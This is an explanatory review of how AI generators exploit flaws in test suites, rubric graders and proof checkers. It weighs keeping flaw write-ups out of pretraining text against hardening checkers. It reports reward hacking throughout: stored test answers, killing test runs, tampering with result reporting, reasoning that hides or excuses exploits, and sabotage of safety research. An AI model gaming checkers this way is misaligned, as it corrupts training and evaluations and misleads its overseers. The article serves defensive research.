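# Keeping checker flaws out of training text versus hardening checkers against known exploits

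## What checkers are, how their flaws become public, and two ways to respond

A large language model can produce answers, programs, plans and proofs much faster than people can read them, so developers leave most of the judging to software. The model that produces this output is the *generator*, and the program or model that accepts, rejects or scores it is the *checker*. A checker that outputs a score or a reward is usually called a *grader*. Developers use checkers to train generators, to compare them on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring procedure), and to decide whether to keep a single proof or program.

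Every checker tests something slightly different from what its designer wants, and much of what people know about these differences is on the public internet. Generators train on text from the internet, and many can search it while they work. Someone who runs a checker can try to keep this knowledge from the generator, or build the checker so that the knowledge is useless. The two responses block different ways a generator could come to exploit a flaw, so the choice between them depends on which of those ways are available to the generator.

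### Three kinds of checker

For code, the usual checker is a test suite, which is a list of inputs with the outputs a correct program should give. The checker runs the generator's program on each input and compares the results with those outputs. Some generators are *agents*, which work through many steps with tools such as a command line. Test suites for agents often check the state in which the agent leaves the machine, for instance whether a service responds or a file has the right contents. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) defines such a task by an instruction in ordinary language, the scripts that assign the reward, and a reference solution. The scripts only approximate the instruction. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, described an example in a 2025 review of its own evaluation logs,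 in which the evaluator wants the agent to fix a specified issue but the grading function requires only that the code pass the unit tests.

Open-ended answers have no expected output to compare with, so developers often use a second model to grade them against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. In medicine, this is attractive because of cost, according to *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), since physicians can write the criteria once and a model can then apply them at scale. In HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. The scoring program adds up the points for every criterion the answer meets, divides by the rubric's total positive points, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Suppose a rubric gives 8 points for sending the patient to emergency care, 5 for asking about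 current medication and −6 for inventing a dose. An answer that recommends emergency care and invents a dose scores (8 − 6)/13, or about 0.15.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a rubric grader can go wrong. The grading model may credit a criterion that the answer does not meet, as when the criterion requires two things and the answer supplies only one. Or the grading model may apply the rubric correctly, but the rubric omits something that matters. A more capable grading model can help with the first problem but not the second, because it has no criterion to apply.

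A proof checker checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, a small program called the kernel only checks complete proofs. Users normally build those proofs with automated helpers called tactics. Every tactic has to pass its result to the kernel, so a bug in a tactic does not threaten the soundness of the whole system, according to the Lean Language Reference. A bug in the kernel, however, can be a *soundness bug*, a flaw that lets a proof checker accept a proof of a false statement. From one false statement, a user can usually derive any other.

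Even a bug-free kernel checks only whether the formal statement has a proof. It doesn't check whether that statement expresses the intended problem, so Lean checking alone does not guarantee a valid benchmark, as *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) concludes. In the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean's developers also distinguish honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to trick the user or the system. They classify unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

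### Flaws, exploits and reward hacking

A *flaw* is a property of a checker that lets it accept something it should reject. An *exploit* is a proposal that the checker accepts because of a flaw rather than for doing the task.

Suppose a programming exercise asks for a function that tells whether a year is a leap year, and the instructions include all three tests: 1996 yes, 2000 yes, 2023 no. A generator can submit a program that stores those three answers in a list and returns them on request. The program passes every test without working out whether any year is a leap year. The flaw is that the tests are few, fixed and visible, and the exploit is the list of stored answers. *SimHack* (2026) describes a suite of programming problems with this flaw, where the prompts include example tests and a generator can write its output to fit them. *TestJack* (2026), which concerns the auditing of coding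 benchmarks, includes a simple probe for such programs, which is to change the input slightly. In the leap-year exercise, testing 2024 would expose the program because it has no stored answer for that year.

Other flaws lie less in the tests than in their surroundings. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the flaws behind past incidents into eight classes, using terms from computer security. Four concern poor separation: the generator's work shares an environment with the checker, holds permissions the task does not need, runs inside the checker, or produces the output on which the verdict depends. The other four are answers the generator can reach, text in an answer that a grading model treats as an instruction, overly loose string matching, and gaps in the scoring logic that award full marks for some property easier to achieve than the task. Some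 flaws are harmless until they combine. In the paper's example, unrestricted internet access may lead to nothing if nothing useful is online.

*Reward hacking* means earning a grader's reward through exploits. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) uses the term for a single attempt that reaches the target reward by bypassing the checker. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses it for a trend over training, in which the generator's reward rises while the true objective falls. Neither definition depends on what the generator meant to do. NIST, the standards agency that includes CAISI, goes by what the evaluator intended, reasoning that an unintended solution spoils a measurement whether or not the model should have known better.

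Checkers also reject good work by mistake. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) gives the example of a grader that compares strings, which may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". Anyone who repairs a flaw has to watch for this, because a checker can block every exploit by rejecting everything.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

In *pretraining*, a developer collects a very large amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts the next piece of text well. The finished model can often reproduce or apply what the documents contained, even though it has no copy of them to consult. *Pretraining filtering* means removing selected text from the collection before training starts.

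*Reinforcement learning* usually comes later and works on the model's own output. The generator answers a problem several times, a checker scores each answer, and the training program makes the better-scoring answers more likely. One common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, gives answer $i$ an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where $r_i$ is 1 if the checker accepts answer $i$ and 0 if it does not, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and the standard deviation of these rewards over all the answers to the problem, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the checker accepts one answer in eight, that answer has an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. Nothing in the formula depends on why the checker accepted it. As Gupta and Joshi note, the method amplifies whatever the checker accepts, mistakes included.

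The same formula gives zero when all eight answers receive the same verdict, and then the generator learns nothing from the problem. Training therefore can't reinforce an exploit that the generator never tries, however easy the flaw is to exploit. Gupta and Joshi define a systematic error as exploitable only when the generator can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. A write-up might therefore matter if it leads the generator to occasionally attempt an exploit that it would never have tried otherwise.

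### Where write-ups appear

A *write-up* is any public text that describes a flaw, and write-ups vary greatly in detail. Research papers range from classifications, like the eight classes above, to complete worked exploits, and some contain both. Software projects also publish flaws routinely. When Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug on 28 July 2026, they used their release note, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), to identify the construct the kernel had handled incompletely and refer readers to the public issue and the repair. The developers of Coq, another proof assistant, maintain a list of critical bugs, Coq's *critical-bugs.md*, with entries going back to version 8.0. A typical entry gives the component, the affected versions, the finder and an issue number, and many entries also give the location of an exploit, sometimes a file in Coq's test suite. The copy that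 accompanies Coq 8.20 begins with six unfixed bugs.

Benchmark audits also make checker flaws public. CAISI published excerpts from transcripts in which its agents had gamed a grader, and the developers of CVE-Bench, a benchmark built on known software vulnerabilities, explained in a blog post which loopholes their updated version closes. Researchers also release exploit transcripts in bulk. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 3,632 transcripts from 331 tasks, each with the original task and the full record of how the agent got past the checker. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines several such collections, including *Terminal Wrench*, into a benchmark for detecting reward hacking.

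People publish these flaws for defensive reasons. Bercovich and colleagues want maintainers to know which tasks to repair and researchers to have real cases to study. But a description precise enough for a maintainer to reproduce a flaw is also precise enough for a capable generator to do the same.

### Three routes to a flaw

A generator's training text may have included a description of the flaw. The generator can then use that information without a network connection, and its transcript may not show where the information came from. The training text can only include descriptions that appeared before the developer collected it.

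The generator may *look up* the flaw while it works, by searching for the checker's name or opening the project's issue tracker. CAISI separates lookup from contamination of the training data because a generator can find material online that was published after its training cut-off. In CAISI's logs, agents looked up answers rather than flaws, searching for published walkthroughs of security puzzles and for later versions of the code they were supposed to repair. The UK's AI Security Institute likewise lists internet searches for solutions among the common kinds of cheating in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Agents can use the same tools to find bug reports about a checker.

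Alternatively, the generator may *discover* the flaw without a write-up. Reinforcement learning gives it many tries, and an exploit that it finds during training and repeats in later work also counts as discovery, because it didn't come from text. A generator that can read the checker's source code can find flaws more directly, so Zhong and colleagues distinguish blind attackers from those with access to the source. Flaws can be discovered even in checkers that specialists maintain with great care. For example, Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in Lean's kernel with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026).

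One route can lead to another. A generator that has read about a class of flaw may recognize an instance in a checker that nobody has written about. Wang and colleagues built an auditing tool that works this way, with a coding agent that uses their eight classes of flaw to search a given benchmark for instances. Once someone publishes a discovery, later generators can read it or look it up.

### Two responses

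*Withholding* keeps knowledge of a checker's flaws from the generator. A developer can filter write-ups of the flaws out of the pretraining corpus. The checker's owner usually has no control over that corpus, but can keep the checker's code and tests private, draw fresh test inputs for every run, or write a new checker after the generator's training text is complete. For example, CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench combines a selection of the public tasks with private ones.

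*Hardening* changes the checker so that exploits fail while legitimate solutions still pass. The working assumption is that the generator knows every published flaw. Kerckhoffs's principle, an older form of this assumption in computer security, requires a system to stay secure even when the opponent knows everything about it except a small, replaceable secret. Wang and colleagues argue that benchmarks must likewise be secure by design.

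In the leap-year exercise, withholding could be as simple as hiding the three test years. A hardened checker might compare the program with a trusted leap-year function on years drawn at random after the submission arrives, so that even a generator with the checker's full code could not store the right answers in a short list. The random draw is also a secret, and a randomized grader on the withholding side relies on the same kind of secret. The two designs differ in how much protection remains once everything else about the checker is public.

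The table gives the aim of each measure; how far it succeeds is a matter for evidence.

| Measure | Flaw read about in training | Flaw looked up during the task | Flaw discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining filtering | Meant to close | Stays open | Stays open |
| Private grader | Meant to close, for this grader | Meant to close, for this grader | Harder without source code to inspect |
| Randomized grader | Makes remembered test values useless | Makes retrieved test values useless | Blocks exploits that need fixed values |
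| Newly written grader | No write-up of it existed | No write-up of it exists yet | Stays open |
| Hardening | Meant to close, for known flaws | Meant to close, for known flaws | Closes only if a repair covers the new flaw |

### Training and evaluation

A grader's verdicts change the generator during training, but during evaluation they affect only what people believe about it. Each exploit accepted in training makes the next one more likely, so the generator can come to exploit a flaw habitually. The grader also judges an enormous number of proposals, and each verdict carries a little information about how it works, so training can expose the workings of a private grader even if nobody publishes anything about it.

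When a grader is used only for evaluation, the generator gets fewer tries and no reinforcement, so it has less chance to discover flaws by trial and error. It may still know of flaws from its training text, and it can search for them if it has internet access. Exploiting a flaw in this setting harms the measurement. According to NIST, the score may not predict performance outside the test, and comparisons between models penalize those that follow the intent of the instructions.

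One project may need both roles. Mahmoud and colleagues train a generator against one grading model, then evaluate the same answers on the same rubrics with a panel of three models from different families. They treat the panel as a stronger reference, but not as the truth. Because the panel's verdicts are not used in training, a gap between its scores and the training grader's can reveal exploits that the grader rewards. Using those verdicts as a reward would put the panel under the same optimization pressure.

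## Does reading about a flaw lead a model to exploit it?

The case for withholding assumes that a generator is more likely to exploit a flaw described in its training text. The text could have this effect by giving facts about a particular checker, for instance that a certain test program counts an interrupted run as a success, or by making claims about language models, for instance that they cheat whenever they get the chance. A generator that has learned only the facts knows how to exploit the checker but may still do the task honestly, while one that has picked up only a tendency to cheat still has to find a flaw.

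Anyone who plans to filter training text needs to know whether write-ups of a particular checker's flaws matter more than general discussion of AI systems that cheat or deceive. The write-ups are few and fairly easy to search for. The general discussion appears throughout news reports, fiction and research papers, and most of it doesn't mention a checker. If that discussion is what makes generators exploit flaws, removing the write-ups won't help much.

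Both effects would be cases of *out-of-context reasoning*, in which a model's behaviour changes because of facts from its training documents that the prompt does not mention. Researchers usually study it with synthetic documents. They choose a set of facts, true or invented, and have a language model write thousands of articles, memos and transcripts in which those facts hold. They then train a pretrained model further on these documents and can compare it with a model that was not trained on them.

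### Documents about how models behave

In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic used this method to test disposition in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They generated two collections of documents about Claude, Anthropic's model. In the pro-hacking collection, Claude always exploits its graders when it can, and Anthropic's training environments are easy to exploit. In the anti-hacking collection, Claude never exploits its graders, and the environments are secure. Both collections discuss reward hacking only in general terms, without demonstrations, so neither would help a model exploit any particular checker.

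The team then gave the models requests that invited them to cut corners, such as a request for a persuasive review of a phone with reported faults, and had another model judge the responses. The largest model hacked in 4.7% of responses before training on either collection of documents, 9.1% after the pro-hacking collection and 3.5% after the anti-hacking one. For a Claude Haiku model, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the pro-hacking collection and fell to 2.9% after the anti-hacking one. Another large model showed no increase after the pro-hacking documents, and the team could not explain why.

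Many of the criteria in this test are vague. A judge might have to decide whether a description was pretentious, for example, so even a well-behaved model will sometimes fail. A second test had a clearer measure. The team gave Haiku simple Python exercises together with the grading code, which included comments pointing out a flaw that let a submission replace the test. Every version of the model therefore had the same information about the flaw, so a difference in behaviour would have to come mainly from disposition. Without synthetic documents, the model attempted the exploit in 0.02% of cases, compared with 0.09% after training on pro-hacking documents and 0.01% after training on anti-hacking documents. Only the model trained on pro-hacking documents ever succeeded, in 0.03% of cases.

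Such rates would hardly matter in a single evaluation, but reinforcement learning could amplify them. Suppose a training run collects 8,000 answers to problems with this flaw. At 0.02%, the expected number of attempts is 1.6, and there is about a one-in-five chance of none at all. At 0.09%, the expected number is about 7, and the chance of none is below one in a thousand. A success rate of 0.03% would give training two or three accepted exploits to reinforce. (The calculation treats the answers as independent and the measured rates as exact, and rates this small are hard to measure.)

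Most developers, however, put a model through other post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. When the team applied realistic versions of it, attempts to overwrite the tests fell to zero or within error of zero. The increase in deceptive behaviour also disappeared, except for a small rise in deceptive reasoning under one scheme. Models trained on the pro-hacking documents still hacked slightly more on the corner-cutting requests under every scheme, although some differences may be noise.

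Post-training may also have suppressed part of the effect without removing it. Hu and colleagues took models that reasoned very little about reward after post-training and trained them further with a grader that accepted both hacks and honest answers. All of the models hacked more after this training, and those that had earlier seen the pro-hacking documents also reasoned about maximizing reward much more often than the others.

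The main limit of this study is the amount of text it used. The pro-hacking collection had about 150 million tokens (the word fragments a model processes), and the models trained on it three times at the end of pretraining. Most of the change appeared within the first 59 million tokens, but even that is far more than the web is likely to contain about one model's habits, so the team did not see an immediate safety concern for current models.

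In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. For some models, they added synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations throughout pretraining, at roughly 1% of the total. They then had the models choose between two written courses of action. A model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action on 45% of questions. Adding documents about misbehaving AI raised this to 51%, and adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered it to 31%. On questions that the synthetic documents did not cover, the documents about misbehaving AI had no effect, but those about well-behaved AI still reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6%.

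After post-training, the model trained with extra documents about AI misbehaviour chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary data. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply imitate whatever they read about AI. The questions also don't directly test whether a model would exploit a checker. They ask it to pick an answer on topics such as deception and power-seeking, so a model could score badly and never exploit a test suite.

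OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports a test closer to real checkers. Researchers trained a model similar in size to o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, on 340 million tokens of the documents from Tice and colleagues. One version got the documents about well-behaved AI, another got those about misbehaving AI, and a third got neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding, without safety training. They still differed in the expected order on the original questions, though by less. Their average scores did not differ significantly on tests with agents, which included coding problems that nobody can solve honestly, so any submission that passes must be an exploit.

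Averaging several different tests could hide an effect limited to the coding problems, but if general discussion of AI misbehaviour strongly influenced reward hacking, the effect should have been clearer in these results. For a generator that goes through a lot of reinforcement learning, what the grader rewards probably matters more than such discussion.

### Documents about how a checker fails

The closest test of how a model acts on a flaw it has only read about comes from an experiment with another purpose. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues wanted a model with a secret objective so that other researchers could practise uncovering it. The objective was to do whatever reward models rate highly. A reward model is a grader trained to imitate human ratings.

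The researchers began by inventing 52 flaws in reward models. One was that reward models score recipes higher if they contain chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. The researchers then generated 522,670 documents set in a world where an Oxford study had discovered these flaws and where users clearly did not share these preferences. After they trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on the documents, the average probability it gave to the correct answer on multiple-choice questions about their contents rose from 42% to 90%.

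Next, the team trained the model to exploit 47 of the 52 flaws. The model first learned from example responses that contained the exploits, and the team tried to leave out every conversation in which one of the other five flaws could have come up. The team then used reinforcement learning with a simulated grader that rewarded the 47 exploits and neither rewarded nor penalized the other five. One of those five was a supposed bias toward poems that end with extra rhymes about the task of writing the poem. The model could not have discovered it by trial and error, because the grader never rewarded such endings.

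The table shows how often the model used an exploit in responses where it could. The starting rates are above zero because ordinary recipes sometimes contain chocolate.

| Point in training | 47 flaws the model was trained to exploit | 5 flaws only the documents described |
|---|---|---|
| Before the documents | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After the example responses | 33% | 34% |
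| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

Marks and colleagues also repeated the later stages with a model that had never seen the documents. Its rate for the five held-out flaws ended at 20%, so most of the rise to 45% must depend on the documents. Two other choices of held-out flaws gave similar results.

The documents by themselves changed the model's behavior very little, partly because of the method. The team had put a marker in front of each document to keep the model from imitating the documents in conversation. Without the marker, the model exploited the flaws more often right after training on them.

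A few example responses that exploited held-out flaws had slipped through the filter, and the documents may have made it easier for the model to learn from them. To check this, the team skipped the example responses and went directly to reinforcement learning. The model still exploited held-out flaws more often. However, this training could still have reinforced held-out exploits, since a response that contained both a rewarded exploit and a held-out one would earn reward as a whole.

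The most natural reading is that reward for some exploits made the model disposed to exploit flaws, and it learned of other exploits from the documents. If that carries over to real checkers, a generator that learned to exploit one badly built grader during training could exploit another that it has only read about, and the second grader's owner would have no control over this.

Two features of the experiment make generalizing from 47 flaws to the other five easier than it would be in practice. First, all 52 belong to the same fictional study, so the documents connect them, whereas real write-ups are scattered across projects. Second, the exploits need no skill. Any model that can write a recipe can add chocolate to it, but it may not be able to write a working exploit against a test suite or a proof checker.

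The same model also responded to flaws that first appeared in a prompt, which resembles a generator looking up a flaw while it works. The team showed it several news articles, one of which reported a new preference of reward models, such as favoring code blocks, and then asked about a different article. They measured how much more often the model followed the preference when that article attributed it to reward models than when it attributed it to another group, such as mathematicians. The difference was near zero both before and after training on the documents, and grew during the later training. It also grew somewhat in the version that skipped the documents.

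### Documents before training with a flawed checker

During reinforcement learning, a generator can learn to exploit its checker's flaws through both reading and trial and error. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 paper by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, describes such an experiment. In one version, a model learned about exploits from synthetic documents, then trained on coding tasks with a checker that those exploits could fool. The model learned to use them and then also misbehaved in unrelated situations, for instance by sabotaging safety research, which is the kind of effect the paper mainly studies. This result doesn't by itself show that reading about the exploits led the model to use them, because it might have found them without the documents.

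A replication at Meta partly separates the two. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models first on synthetic documents about the environment that runs and tests code, then on ordinary instructions, and then with reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. The checker was open to three known exploits: ending the test run before the test program records a failure, defeating the comparison with the expected answer, and interfering with the reporting of results. The prompt mentioned none of them. The team counted a submission as an exploit only if it contained one of the three, passed the training checker and failed a stricter one.

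All four models came to exploit the checker. They settled on different exploits, and the smallest model started later and did it less often. In many of the submissions, the reasoning left out the exploit or presented it as legitimate. This was true of nearly all exploits by two of the models, so a reader of their transcripts would have learned little about where the idea came from. The two Qwen models also learned an exploit that was not among the three: they stored the expected answers, which got past the stricter checker as well.

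To test whether the documents and reinforcement learning were both necessary, Hu and colleagues at Meta made one model with only the documents and another with only reinforcement learning. They measured how far exploits spread from each model by giving several of its accepted submissions to a fresh model as reference material, then having the fresh model write its own code. Some fresh models copied the exploit in most of their submissions when the references came from a model with both the documents and reinforcement learning, but the rate was near zero when the references came from a model with only one of them.

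The simplest explanation is that a model with only one ingredient seldom used the exploits itself. If so, the documents made a large difference. This is an inference, because the comparison measures the fresh model's behaviour. A direct test would compare the trained models' own exploit rates.

Hu and colleagues at Meta point out that coding models may already know how ending a process or hooking into a test program affects an evaluation. This is also a problem for the "no documents" condition, and it would affect any experiment with existing models. The knowledge can come from ordinary manuals, which describe the relevant features without calling them flaws. Filtering out every write-up of an exploit would leave these manuals in the corpus, and a developer could hardly remove them when training a model to write tests.

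The reference material affected the models very differently. When shown ten submissions from the same source, Claude Opus 4.7 used an exploit in 84.9% of its own submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. All three had the same working example in view, and lack of skill is an unlikely reason for GPT-5.5's low rate, since it is a strong model. Among models that know about an exploit, disposition can evidently determine whether they use it almost never or most of the time.

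Some documents convey both facts about reward hacking and an attitude toward it. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) generated about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find and repair flaws. They trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on these documents mixed with ordinary text. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and prompts that contained hints about the exploits. Nearly every run with the documents learned to hack, after 10 to 15 training steps, while some runs without them never did. Among the runs that learned, however, the final hacking rate was about 100% with or without the documents.

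In this setting, the documents made exploits appear sooner and more reliably but did not change the rate they eventually reached. Jose and Stastny attribute the speed-up to the documents' facts and favourable framing together. Their design does not separate the two, so a developer can't tell from it whether to worry about descriptions of exploits or about text that excuses them.

Jose and Stastny mainly wanted to know whether the favourable framing would keep a model that hacks from misbehaving more widely. Instead, it made the wider misbehaviour worse. The trained models spoke well of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning, but once they had learned to hack they scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models without the documents. A generator's stated view of reward hacking is therefore a poor guide to how its training text has affected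 it. In a control experiment, documents that linked reward hacking to consequentialist ethics (judging actions by their results) made models that learned to hack give more consequentialist answers, as intended. Jose and Stastny suggest that synthetic documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an existing one.

### From synthetic documents to real write-ups

These experiments suggest that text can lead a generator to a flaw it was never rewarded for exploiting, provided the generator is already inclined to look for exploits. In practice, that inclination came from reward for other exploits. The evidence that text creates the inclination is weaker, and in the Anthropic study, the effect on the most blatant exploit disappeared after normal post-training.

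None of the experiments used real write-ups in realistic numbers. The hidden-objectives audit used an average of about 10,000 documents for each flaw, while a flaw in a real checker might get an issue report, a release note and a few forum posts. But a real write-up often includes a working exploit, which most of the synthetic documents lacked. More capable models may also learn more from fewer documents. Hu and colleagues at Anthropic expect that the effects they had to produce artificially might then appear with ordinary pretraining data. So the experiments may overstate the risk for present models and understate it for later ones.

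A direct test would need a checker with a real flaw that no existing text describes. Researchers would pretrain two generators on corpora that differ only in a handful of scattered documents. One corpus would include write-ups of the flaw, and the other would include the same number of documents about the checker that omit the flaw, so that familiarity with the checker could not explain a difference. Both generators would go through the same post-training, then the same reinforcement learning with the flawed checker. Another pair, one trained with added stories about models that cheat and one without, would show how much depends on a model's disposition to cheat. Each condition would need several runs, because similar runs can differ in whether they learn to hack at all.

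One generator's training text could also usefully include write-ups of a flaw that the checker doesn't have. As with the five held-out flaws in the hidden-objectives audit, attempts to exploit this flaw would never be rewarded, so the generator couldn't learn the exploit by trial and error. If it attempted the exploit more often than the other generator, the text would be the cause.

Such a test takes a lot of computing time. A single pretraining run for Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for a model far behind the current best. Adding the documents only near the end of pretraining would save most of that time. In their experiments, late documents changed the pretrained models more than documents spread throughout pretraining, so the shorter test would tend to exaggerate the danger, which is acceptable for a first test.

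The researchers would have to record both the step at which exploits first appear and the exploit rate at the end of reinforcement learning. If the generator trained without the write-ups reaches the same rate a few hundred steps later, which the results from *Shallow Beliefs* make plausible, then withholding the write-ups has only delayed the exploit, and a developer who trains for long enough will still see it.

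## Filtering descriptions of flaws out of training text

Even if removing write-ups of checker flaws from training text only delays an exploit, a developer might want the delay, provided that the filtering takes few resources and misses few of them. Researchers have tested pretraining filtering mostly on biology, medicine and weapons, to stop models from helping people do harm. Removing write-ups of checker flaws would involve the same steps, so these experiments are the best available guide to how many resources the steps take and how well they work.

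### From a target to a tested model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed public account of such a filter. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed material related to biological weapons. They kept the rest of the training the same, so any difference between the models should come from the missing text.

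A developer must first define what the model should not know. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice biology questions that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. For checker flaws, a developer could start from the broad classes of reward hacking in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation. These classes are exploiting the test suite, lowering the quality of the solution, and manipulating the environment where the code runs. Ordinary manuals for test software would still be hard to classify.

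The next step is to collect labelled examples. The WMDP-Bio team had already assembled 24,453 papers that contain the target knowledge and 66,360 on general biology. A filter trained only on scientific papers might miss the same facts in other kinds of text, so O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, articles and exams, and had a larger model label about 75,000 web documents. A developer who collected write-ups of checker flaws only from research papers and official bug lists would introduce a similar bias, because people also describe flaws on forums and in code comments.

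The team then used a language model to extract technical terms from the target papers. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled biology papers were in the target papers. This left 6,178 terms, many of them names of viruses, proteins and laboratory methods. The filter searched every document for these terms and let through the 91.58% of the roughly 410 million pretraining documents that contained fewer than two.

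A developer can remove the other 8.42% or have a *classifier* check it. The classifier was a small language model that the team trained on the labelled examples to estimate whether a document contains the target knowledge. The team's strong filter used no classifier and removed all 8.42%. A second version used the same keyword filter for most of pretraining but added the classifier for the last stage, when the models read a smaller collection with more scientific text. It removed about 5% of that collection, compared with 9.4% for keywords alone. Even when the classifier reviewed every document the keywords flagged in both stages, building and running the filter took only 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The strong filter takes even less computation because it doesn't run a classifier.

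Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, and the filtered ones repeated a little text to reach that total. Testing for missing knowledge was difficult because a model can get many WMDP-Bio questions right without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer would score 46%, and three other models answered 405 of the questions correctly without seeing the question text. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those 405 and made a second test in which the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare the options.

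On the reduced multiple-choice test, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the model with the strong filter scored 35.4%. Guessing would score 25%. On the second test, the scores were 36.3% and 24.4%, so the filtered model did no better than chance. On MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, the unfiltered model scored 44.9% and the filtered model 43.2%. With the classifier in the last stage, the MMLU score was 44.8% and the biology scores were about as low as with the strong filter.

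The team also tried to restore the knowledge by *fine-tuning*, which is further training of a finished model. After 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the labelled papers, the filtered models had improved but still knew less than the unfiltered one. The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of a topic. Circuit breaking wore off quickly, even with fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which did not change the filtered models' scores. Suppressed knowledge may therefore return in any generator that goes through a lot of later training, even if nobody tries to restore it.

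Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. The team had Claude write 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of target papers. The filtered models scored near chance without the abstracts, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included them. The filter would therefore offer little protection against a generator that can look up a write-up of a flaw while it works.

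### Other filters and stronger measures

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on its own models. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and reported a 33% relative drop on a test of harmful knowledge. Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, and guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

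$$1 - \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33$$

Performance on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. The effect on harmful knowledge is small in absolute terms, so a developer who needs a fact to be absent would want a stronger one.

Chen and colleagues had no labelled data, so they used language models to write harmful and harmless sample documents, and compared all their classifiers on these except a simple search for listed names. A large model with written instructions did best. But when they combined it with their smaller classifier to filter real pretraining text, the filter failed. A model trained on the filtered text scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained without filtering. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the samples. A developer who tested a filter on invented write-ups of checker flaws could be misled in the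 same way.

Both teams removed whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens, so a document could lose the phrase "insert the catheter" and keep the rest. They chose medicine as the subject to remove and biology as the closest subject to keep, and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. In the more effective version, a placeholder replaced each medical token. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the equivalent was about 30 times less computation. Both factors grew with model size.

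The growth may not continue. Rathi and Radford point out that a capable enough model might learn from the few samples that slip through, which would make filtering less effective as models improve. They also found that when they flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could make up for a poor classifier by removing far more text, but the models then did worse on everything else.

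In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. They removed the most medical 20% of the corpus and kept the most medical quarter of the removed text as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting those examples. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. At about one billion parameters, the suppressed model needed 20 times as much medical text as a model trained with filtering alone.

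It needed 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of its pretraining text, while the other needed 0.10 million. Both numbers are far smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the teams measured different things. Matching an unfiltered model at predicting medical text may require far fewer tokens than matching one at answering expert questions.

Suppression could also make a coding model worse at software testing. It harmed performance in biology, the subject closest to the suppressed text, more than in general subjects, and software testing is the subject closest to checker flaws. Glarou and Jaggi note that when the classifier wrongly selects a useful document as a negative example, the developer trains the model against it instead of only withholding it.

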